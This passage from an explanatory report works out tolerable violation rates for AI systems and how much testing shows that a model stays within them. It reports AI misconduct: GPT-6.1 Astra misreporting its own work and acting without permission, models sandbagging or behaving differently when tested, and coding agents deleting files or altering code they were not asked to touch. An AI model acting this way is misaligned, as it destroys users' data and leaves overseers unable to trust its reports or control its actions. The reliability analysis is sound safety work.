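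The standard's guidance splits the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that the situation then hurts someone. The first chance is hard to estimate for software. Under IEC 62304, the companion standard for medical software, manufacturers deciding how strictly to develop their software must assume that it will fail. They then consider how bad the result would be and what outside the software could prevent it. The maker of a triage chatbot would have to identify what could keep a wrong answer from causing a death, and a patient alone at home may have no such safeguard.

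Another approach is to require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. French railway engineers know this rule as *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar comparison, between self-driving cars and careful, competent human drivers. The rule is attractive because nobody has to name an acceptable number of deaths. But someone has to choose the comparison. If nurses on a telephone line miss 5 percent of emergencies, a chatbot that replaces them may miss 5 percent. If most of its users would otherwise have asked nobody, and 20 percent of those with an emergency would have stayed at home, the same chatbot may miss 20 percent. (These figures are invented.)

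The word "overall" also allows a new system to be worse for some people. A chatbot could still pass if it missed more strokes than the nurses did but fewer heart attacks.

### From a yearly limit to a violation rate

A yearly limit becomes a violation rate in four steps. Start with the number of times a year that one person uses the system. Only some of those uses are occasions on which the instruction matters, the model violates the instruction on some of those occasions, and only some violations do harm. So

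yearly harm per user = N × s × v × h,

where N is uses per year, s is the share of uses in which the instruction matters, v is the violation rate and h is the chance that a violation causes the harm. If T is the tolerable yearly harm per user, the violation rate must satisfy

v ≤ T / (N × s × h).

Take a triage chatbot with the instruction "send emergencies to emergency care". Assume that each user has one triage conversation a year, that 2 percent of conversations concern an emergency, and that a missed emergency kills the patient 1 percent of the time. For T, use HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk, one death per million users a year. Then

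v ≤ 0.000001 / (1 × 0.02 × 0.01) = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

A million users have 20,000 emergencies a year. The chatbot is allowed to miss 100 of them, and one of those 100 patients dies. The limit on under-triage, which means sending patients to less urgent care than they need, is therefore 1 in 200 emergencies. This rate falls within safety integrity level 2 of IEC 61508.

None of these inputs is known precisely, so the next table changes each of them tenfold and leaves the others as they were.

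| Assumption | Starting value | Limit on under-triage if ten times higher | Limit if ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage conversations per user per year | 1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Share that are emergencies | 2% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Chance that a missed emergency kills | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Tolerable deaths per million users per year | 1 | 5% | 0.05% |

A tenfold error in any assumption changes the limit tenfold, because the formula only multiplies and divides, and errors in several assumptions can compound. If the true values of the first three assumptions are all ten times higher, the limit is 0.0005 percent, or one missed emergency in 200,000. If they are all ten times lower, the chatbot could miss every emergency and stay within the limit. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which facts a company needs than for setting a precise threshold.

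The choice of band matters more than any one of these facts. HSE's upper limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, and using it for T would allow the chatbot to miss half of all emergencies. Few people would call that tolerable, though ChatGPT Health missed slightly more than half in a test that Pulse reported. Even within the limit, HSE would still require the operator to make every reasonably practicable improvement.

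A company can count conversations from its logs, and doctors can estimate the share of emergencies from a sample. The chance of death, h, is much harder to estimate because the company rarely learns what happened to the patient. It should count only deaths that the bad advice caused, which excludes deaths among people who would have waited anyway. If the advice persuades 60 percent of patients to wait, and waiting raises their risk of dying from 3 to 5 percent, then h is 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 percent.

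The average of h can also mislead. Suppose half the emergencies kill 1.9 percent of the patients the chatbot fails to send to hospital and the other half kill 0.1 percent, so the average is still 1 percent. A chatbot that misses 0.5 percent of all emergencies causes 1.9 deaths per million users if it misses only the more dangerous kind, but 0.1 if it misses only the milder kind. The company should therefore calculate the harm for each kind of emergency and add up the results.

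It should do the same for different kinds of user. A heart patient who consults the chatbot ten times a year, with an emergency one time in ten, has 50 times as many emergencies as the average user. At a violation rate of 0.5 percent, that patient's yearly risk is 50 in a million. Reducing that to one in a million would require the chatbot to miss no more than 0.01 percent of emergencies. HSE's limits apply to the risk to an individual, so a company that calculates only the average risk may far exceed them for the people who depend on its product most.

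The limit also has to cover the other ways the chatbot might harm its users, such as recommending a dangerous dose or mishandling a suicidal person. If there are ten dangers in all and each gets an equal share of the limit, as in aviation, the share for missed emergencies is a tenth of a death per million users, and the permitted rate falls to 0.05 percent.

Even if each user's risk is acceptable, the total number of deaths may not be. With 40 million users (another assumption), a violation rate of 0.5 percent means 40 deaths a year. If these are spread over the year and the country, the operator may never notice a pattern. But a faulty update that made the chatbot miss every emergency would cause about 22 deaths a day, passing 50 in a little over two days. Under HSE's criterion for industrial sites, such an update should happen less than once in 5,000 years. HSE warns that the criterion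 may not suit very different hazards, and a software fault is one. Even so, the calculation gives the operator a good reason to release updates to a small share of users first.

The formula works for losses other than deaths. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 1,000 jobs a year, 1 percent of the jobs offer a chance to delete live data against instructions, and 5 percent of such deletions are beyond repair. An employer that tolerates one permanent loss per 1,000 developers a year needs a violation rate of at most

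0.001 / (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.2 percent.

This limit is stricter than the one for triage, even though a failure would not kill anyone, because the agent has ten opportunities a year to break its rule, while the triage model has only one every fifty years for the average patient.

### What AI rules require

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout a system's life and to reduce the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article gives a number, so providers have to choose their own thresholds. A calculation like the one above is one way to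 justify the choice.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients. AI in many medical devices is also high-risk. Whether a consumer health chatbot counts as high-risk depends partly on what its maker says it is for. Ordinary drafting assistants and coding agents mostly are not high-risk.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these articles to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

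The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It recommends that organisations identify, measure and manage their risks, and stop developing or using a system with unacceptable risks until they can manage them. The framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, but leaves that to organisations, their industries and the law.

The AI Act gives developers of the largest general-purpose models separate duties, which OpenAI addresses in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The death toll is almost the same as in HSE's criterion, but HSE also specifies how often such an accident may happen. A developer can't work out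 from a definition of severity alone how unlikely the event has to be.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI used reliability as a reason not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the launch even though the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its explanation in the headline.

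Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. For a coding agent, the two faults together are worse than either alone, because acting without permission raises the violation rate and false reports make violations harder for a reviewer to detect.

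Jain's explanation resembles the rule that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces, in that it compares the new model with the old one rather than with a tolerable number of incidents. Rabanser and colleagues recommend something similar for agents, that no improvement elsewhere can offset a decline in safety. This kind of standard is easy to apply, but it permits whatever was wrong with the earlier model. It can also block a release that would reduce harm overall, for example if a new model were slightly worse at asking permission but made far fewer destructive mistakes.

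OpenAI's published requirements are mostly qualitative. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from deploying a model with a high level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, including training the model to behave well, isolating it during research, blocking harmful actions and monitoring. A company can have all of these layers without deciding how often they may fail.

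Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted more information. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and said no carmaker should release one. But all brakes sometimes fail, and regulators let carmakers sell cars because brake failures are rare enough. Baronchelli also pointed out that OpenAI's information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model missed an acceptable standard narrowly or by a lot.

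### Whether hardware standards fit language models

Engineers can measure a valve's failure rate by running many identical valves until they wear out. A language model doesn't wear out. Its failures come from its training, its instructions or the request, and every copy has the same weakness. For similar reasons, IEC 61508 and aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, don't assign failure rates to software itself. They require stricter development and checking when a failure would be more serious. A company that measured 0.5 percent under-triage therefore couldn't claim that its chatbot met level 2, even though the number is in the right range.

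Software failures can still have a probability. Decades of research define software reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a given time in a given environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition to language models by replacing the time with a number of future tasks. These tasks are drawn from the operational profile, so the outcome is uncertain even if the model's weaknesses are fixed. Some standards already measure the protection systems of nuclear power stations by their probability of failure on demand.

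This reply works better for a triage chatbot than for a coding agent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session and doesn't affect the next. They say that agents that carry memory between steps break this assumption and need fundamentally different methods. Baronchelli adds that tests of single agents can't always predict how a group of them will behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in other safety-critical industries. It treats them as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

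These problems affect the evidence that a model meets the limit, not the limit itself. A missed heart attack does the same harm whether the mistake came from a language model or a faulty monitor, so there is no obvious reason to tolerate more such deaths from language models. But the methods engineers use to show that a system meets the limit may not carry over, and it's unclear whether any affordable test could show this for very low rates. Where the evidence is weak, the older standards suggest relying less on the estimated rate and more on protection outside the model. In Science Media Centre's collection, Fazl Barez of Oxford's AI governance initiative similarly calls for safeguards that detect when a model crosses a boundary and let people intervene, because tests can't reveal everything it might do in a new situation.

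### Who decides what is tolerable

No experiment could show that HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 is the right one. HSE acknowledges that the boundaries between its bands come from negotiation and reflect the values of the people involved. Its criterion for accidents with 50 deaths goes back to the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged that the risk remaining after improvements was just tolerable. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by the engineering consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses them.

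Which limit a chatbot should meet is also debatable. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 is for people who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, such as those who live near a power station. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain have chosen to use it, which might justify a higher limit. But they can't judge how reliable it is, which might justify a lower one. The chatbot may also save people who would otherwise have stayed at home. HSE similarly notes that electricity kills a few people every year but saves many more.

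A company that releases a chatbot without setting a limit on risk still makes a value judgement. If the chatbot has 5 percent under-triage, the company has accepted about ten deaths per million users a year, on the assumptions above, whether or not anyone did the calculation. Writing the limit down lets patients, doctors and regulators dispute it. HSE's framework was originally meant partly to allow this, since HSE believed the public should have an accurate account of industrial risks and how operators control them.

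The stronger complaint is about who makes the judgement. Elected ministers decided about Canvey Island after a debate in Parliament. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Barez argues that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to set enforceable limits. Until governments do, a developer under commercial pressure can loosen its threshold, and outsiders will have trouble noticing if it never published a number.

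## How much testing shows that a threshold is met

A model that exceeds a company's limit on violations can still pass a test by luck. If it breaks a rule on 1 percent of occasions, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 trials without a violation. The lower the limit, the more trials the company needs to rule out luck.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model violates an instruction with probability v on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − v)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest violation rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

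(1 − v)^n = 0.05

v ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The second line uses the approximation ln(1 − v) ≈ −v for small v. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so a clean run gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. By this rule, known as the rule of three, 300 clean trials support a limit of 1 percent, 3,000 support 0.1 percent, and three million support one in a million.

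A single violation raises the bound by more than half.

| Violations found | Bound after n trials | Bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% | 773 |

The required number of trials grows with each failure in much the same way under a looser standard. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs for simulated robots, calculates that showing with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

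The tester should fix the number of trials and the permitted number of violations in advance, because rerunning or extending a test after a violation makes an unreliable model more likely to pass. A model with a violation rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a violation, but a 19 percent chance of doing so at least once in four attempts. Even extending the test from 299 to 473 trials after one violation raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

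Many existing tests are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare ones. Kaur (2026) reached this conclusion in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* after auditing eight sets of safety tests. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, which is enough to support a failure rate limit of 1 percent but only about a sixth of the number needed to support a limit of 0.1 percent.

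### Why testing alone can't reach the lowest rates

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing software cannot show that its failure rate is very low. Both responded to targets like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testing one until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure.

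Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If software has run for t hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t / (t + t) = 1/2.

An observer must therefore see the software run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion without failure. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the need for such long tests, because the common faults show up first and each later fix improves the software less. In one command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average.

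Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its chance of failing on each one must be extremely small. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that get few inputs and can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A chatbot that each patient consults once a year is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, and testers can run thousands of conversations at once. At one cent per conversation, three million would cost $30,000.

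In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier argument and wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and about whatever judges the answers now mattered more. With three million conversations, a grader that is wrong 2 percent of the time would flag about 60,000 good responses. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that other writers had attributed to them. How low a failure rate a company can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence the company can afford.

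### Ways to manage with fewer trials

A team may have good reason to trust a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that trust with the test results. But the conclusion could then depend mostly on the team's optimism. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if a team tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure, it essentially has to believe in those odds before the test.

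Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The team states only what it can defend, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with that statement. Take the 0.5 percent limit on missed emergencies from the triage calculation. The ordinary method requires 598 clean trials. Suppose the team was 90 percent sure before testing that the miss rate was no higher than 0.05 percent. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.05 percent with probability 0.9, and otherwise only just over the limit, where it is hardest to detect. After 166 clean trials, the probability that the model is within the limit is

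(0.9 × 0.9995^166) / (0.9 × 0.9995^166 + 0.1 × 0.995^166) = 95 percent.

If the team was only 10 percent sure beforehand, it needs 1,140 clean trials, almost twice as many as under the ordinary method. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the ordinary method, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if prior confidence is strong and 476 million if it is weak.

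For a car, the prior confidence might come from a simple emergency braking system that engineers can verify by conventional means. A language model has no such component, and a developer's good record provides only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula in which a developer whose last n products all met the target has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it again. After three successes, that is 80 percent, less than the 90 percent assumed above.

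More targeted tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur compares ordinary prompts with a determined attack that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. For deciding whether a model's violation rate is 0.1 or 0.05 percent, one failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a violation. These success rates are hypothetical, and the comparison depends on the gap between them. If the attack also succeeded against 90 percent of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence of safety.

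Testing layered safeguards separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together, if the filter is tested on invented attempts. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that a coding agent attempts a forbidden deletion on fewer than 0.1 percent of occasions, and 300 more show that a separate filter misses fewer than 1 percent of attempts invented by the testers. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one deletion in 100,000 occasions, which would take 300,000 trials to show directly. The multiplication is valid only if the filter catches the agent's real attempts as often as the invented ones. Checking that with 300 real attempts would also take 300,000 trials if the agent makes one attempt per 1,000 occasions.

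Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several versions of a program and letting them vote. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Safeguards built on language models may share even more weaknesses. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that when the same model underlies several layers, one hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation may defeat them all. A layer of a different kind, such as a permission the agent lacks, is more convincing because engineers can inspect it. British nuclear regulators took this approach in the early 1990s. According to Littlewood and Strigini, their guidelines assumed that safety software would fail at least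 once in 10,000 demands, however good it was, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection.

Staged release accepts that some doubt will remain. Strigini (2025) illustrates the problem with new airliners. Suppose 90 percent of certified designs have an accident on no more than one flight in ten million, but the other 10 percent turn out to have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new design then faces a risk of about

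0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the certification was wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where such assessments were badly wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), the same researchers propose starting with a small rollout, so that a mistaken assessment can do little harm, and using the record of safe operation to justify each expansion.

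### The operational profile

All these calculations assume that the trials match the operational profile, the mix of requests in real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability relative to a given profile, so the same model has a different reliability for each group of users.

Their results show how much the mix of requests can matter. GPT-4o answered 91 percent of questions correctly on a reading test with yes-or-no answers and 55 percent on another with multiple-choice questions from school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90 and 84 percent. If nine-tenths of requests resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, GPT-4o would get 87 percent right and Sonnet 4.5 would get 89 percent. With those proportions reversed, they would get 59 and 85 percent.

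A measured violation rate can also be too low if the test set has a smaller share of difficult requests than real use does. Suppose a help desk chatbot breaks its refund rules in 0.1 percent of simple requests and 5 percent of disputed ones. If 2 percent of the test cases are disputes, the measured rate is about 0.2 percent. If disputes make up 20 percent of real requests, the actual rate is about 1.1 percent, and running more trials with the original mix would not reveal the difference.

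Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest building a profile from a system's logs. The company collects real requests, assigns each to a category, counts how often each category occurs, and updates the frequencies as new logs arrive. Before launch there are no logs, so the first profile has to come from a pilot or a similar product. The researchers had no usage data and weighted each task by the size of the benchmark it came from, a method they say would not be suitable for a real deployment.

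One method for estimating reliability groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and smaller subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps where there are few trials. The method also starts from a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, so it produces a range of estimates. In a simulation with a known reliability of 58.6 percent, its central estimates ran from 57.4 to 58.2 percent when it used the true profile, and from 57.1 to 57.5 percent when it used the sizes of the datasets instead.

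A sample that matches the profile can still contain too few cases from a small group. If 1 percent of a help desk's messages are in Welsh, a random sample of 3,000 has about 30 of them. If the model has no failures in the sample, the result supports an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate for users overall, but only about 10 percent for Welsh speakers. A company that owes Welsh speakers the same protection has to test 3,000 messages in Welsh.

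### What invalidates a result

A test result applies to one version of the model, with one set of instructions, under the conditions of the test. When the vendor updates the model, the company has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a car needs after an update if the earlier version has driven the required 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and if they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra worse than its predecessor in two respects, so it is hard to justify being nearly certain that an update has made nothing worse. It is also hard to justify such confidence in a fix for a fault that the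 test revealed, since a bad fix can do more harm than the original fault.

A new system prompt also needs a new test. In the experiments by McCauley and colleagues, adding a few clauses to a rule cut violations by more than two-thirds, and a careless edit could presumably increase them. Adding rules for one department can lower compliance with another department's rules, so the test needs to cover the existing rules as well as the new ones.

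Tests with a single question and answer don't cover long conversations, in which models follow instructions less reliably. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest treating a whole session as one trial, as engineers do with the continuous sensor readings in nuclear protection systems. If real conversations last 30 turns, each trial should too, so 300 trials would require 300 conversations of that length.

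Repeating a prompt may add little evidence. Suppose a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to the same prompt. The 300 clean responses then count as only 30 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence between runs, but GPT-6.2 Astra was close to this extreme on the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Slight rewordings of a prompt also give overlapping evidence, though the overlap is smaller. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work that found even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

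The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. A model might also follow its rules during tests and break them in use. If it does, more trials of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because they all measure how it behaves when tested. Testers can make trials harder to distinguish from real work, for example by replaying real requests with the real tools attached, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. No test before release can therefore replace records of what the model does afterwards.

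### From a target rate to a release

A company can put all this together in six steps.

1. Define the violation, the occasions that count as trials, and the highest acceptable rate.
2. Build the operational profile and draw the trials from it, with extra trials for small groups that need their own limit.
3. Choose the number of trials and the permitted number of violations before running any.
4. Run the trials on the exact model version, system prompt and tools that users will get, and at realistic lengths.
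5. If the model passes, release it to a few users first. If it fails, fix it and start again with new trials.
6. Keep counting violations after release, and repeat the test when anything important changes.

The coding agent from the discussion of tolerable risk must not delete live data against instructions more than 0.2 percent of the times it has the chance. Only one job in 100 offers that chance, so testing on ordinary jobs would take 100 times as many trials as testing only on jobs that do. The company therefore collects those jobs from its logs and recreates them with a copy of the database. Software can then check whether the data is still there, which avoids most grading errors.

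The number of trials depends on how good the company thinks the model is. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.05 percent, a quarter of the limit. Under each plan in the next table, a model with a violation rate at the limit would pass no more than 5 percent of the time.

| Violations allowed | Trials | Chance that the 0.05% model passes | Cost at $12 per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 47% | $18,000 |
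| 1 | 2,380 | 67% | $29,000 |
| 2 | 3,150 | 79% | $38,000 |
| 3 | 3,880 | 87% | $47,000 |
| 4 | 4,580 | 92% | $55,000 |

The assumed $12 per trial covers $2 for running the agent and $10 for an engineer to prepare the job. The cheapest plan would reject this model more than half the time even though it meets the limit, so the company would do better to spend $55,000 and allow up to four violations. If both the limit and the model's violation rate were ten times lower, the same plan would take about 46,000 trials and cost $550,000.

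Suppose the agent passes with two violations, and the company has 1,000 developers who each give it 1,000 jobs a year. The company first runs a three-month trial with 100 of them, during which the agent has about 250 chances to delete live data. If it makes no forbidden deletions, the company can conclude only that the rate is below about 1.2 percent, which adds little to the test result. The trial is meant to expose a serious mistake in the test. If the true rate were 10 percent, the agent would make about 25 forbidden deletions during the trial, of which one or two would be beyond repair. A full release would have caused about ten times as many in the same three months.

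After full release, the agent has about 2,500 chances a quarter to break the rule. It would do so once or twice at the expected rate and five times at the limit. Whenever the company counts four or more violations in a quarter, it could return to the previous version while it investigates. At the expected rate, this policy would cause a false alarm in about 4 percent of quarters. It would catch a model at the limit nearly 75 percent of the time, and a model with a violation rate of 0.5 percent almost every time.

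These figures assume that the company notices every violation. If only half appear in its logs, a model at the limit would set off the alarm in just 24 percent of quarters. The company can measure the detection rate by making test deletions in a copy of the system and counting how many appear in the logs, then lower the alarm threshold to compensate.

Waiting a quarter is also too slow after a sudden change, such as a vendor's update. Rerunning 300 of the original trials costs about $600, since the jobs already exist, and would detect a violation rate of 1 percent or more at least 95 percent of the time. This rerun would usually miss a rise from 0.05 to 0.2 percent, so the company still has to run the full test on a new version before it can say the version meets the limit.

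## Coding agents: project rules and destructive actions

A coding agent is a language model that can use a programmer's tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a program called the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and proposes the next action, repeating this until it judges the job finished. A command can do anything the agent's account has permission to do, so an agent asked only to correct a spelling mistake can often also erase a database.

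Project files such as AGENTS.md mix rules that protect data with rules that keep commit messages tidy. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) searched 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files. In October 2026, 26.3 percent had at least one of the two, as did 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. Among projects with these files, the median length of the instructions was 818 words. The most common specific rules were to check the work before declaring it finished and to write tests, each in about half of these projects. More than three-quarters of the projects prohibited something, but prohibitions made up only 16 percent of the average project's directives. About three-quarters of directives had no stated reason, so an agent often can't tell from the file which rules protect data.

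### How often agents follow project files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance in real work. It matched 621 versions of project files with 6,541 commits (recorded changes to a project) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made in 268 public projects.

A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files and classified 6,552 of them as clear, feasible and checkable from the changed files alone. A second model then wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test examples for each instruction. The researchers kept a script only if it passed at least two of the tests and another script largely agreed with it. That left 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one commit.

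Mean compliance was 59.8 percent, but few instructions had a rate near the mean. For 54.4 percent of instructions, agents complied in every applicable commit. They complied in none for 37.3 percent, and in some but not all for the remaining 8.3 percent.

Part of this split comes from small samples. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and a quarter of instructions had just one, so they could only score 0 or 100 percent. But among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2 percent still scored 0 or 100 percent. If agents had a 60 percent chance of following any instruction in any commit, fewer than 9 percent of those instructions would have done so. The agents therefore resemble the model with the blind spot more than the erratic one.

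The scripts are a bigger worry. One of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand and found that only 71.3 percent tested what the instruction required. The faulty ones could also have produced some of the extreme scores. Many treated an example in the project file, such as a particular filename, as the requirement itself, and would fail almost any commit. Others passed any commit in which they found nothing relevant. If the same share of all 2,053 scripts is faulty, about 590 are. Even if all 590 had wrongly given scores of zero, there would still be nearly 180 instructions, or 9 percent of the total, that agents never followed, and the true figure could be much higher.

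| Kind of instruction | Number checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the software | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When the researchers left out instructions with few commits, the only difference between categories that remained was the one between implementation details and testing. Copilot followed 66.0 percent of its instructions on average, compared with 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for Codex. The instructions in Copilot's project files may be easier to follow, and the researchers don't break the results down by model version.

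The study also doesn't show that the files caused the compliance, since an agent might have used the right naming style anyway. But Voria and colleagues cite some evidence that files have an effect, from an experiment in which agents used a tool far more often when the project file named it.

A commit records changes to files but not everything else the agent did. It doesn't show whether the agent followed an instruction to run the linter, a program that checks code style, or obeyed a ban on touching the live database. The 59.8 percent figure therefore applies to coding conventions and is almost no evidence about destructive actions.

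For conventions, the split is fairly helpful, because a team that checks every rule against a few commits will find most of the ones its agent never follows. It can then reword those rules or move them into a commit hook, a script that runs before each commit and can reject it. Voria and colleagues warn that checking only a handful of rules reveals little about the others.

### Changes nobody asked for

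Agents also overstep limits that no project file spells out. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,400 small tasks built from 115 real projects to look for 11 types of violation. The tasks include writing a function, moving it to another file, deleting a file and running a test. Four of the violation types concern code, such as altering text the agent should have left alone, and four concern creating, reading, updating or deleting files. The other three are changes to the computer's setup, wasted computing resources and failure to do the task.

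The models, all from 2025, were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which each ran in three open-source scaffolds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran in Claude Code. GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold altered existing descriptions in 59.3 percent of code-writing tasks, compared with 2.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 deleted a file it hadn't been asked to delete in 12 percent of file-management tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 12 to 24 percent, depending on the scaffold. The most common violation was reading too few or too many files, which reached 98.5 percent in one setup, but reading an extra file rarely does serious harm.

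The scaffold mattered as much as the model for some violations. GPT-5 left invalid code in 0.2 percent of code-writing tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and 31.8 percent in Agno. A compliance rate therefore describes a model and scaffold together.

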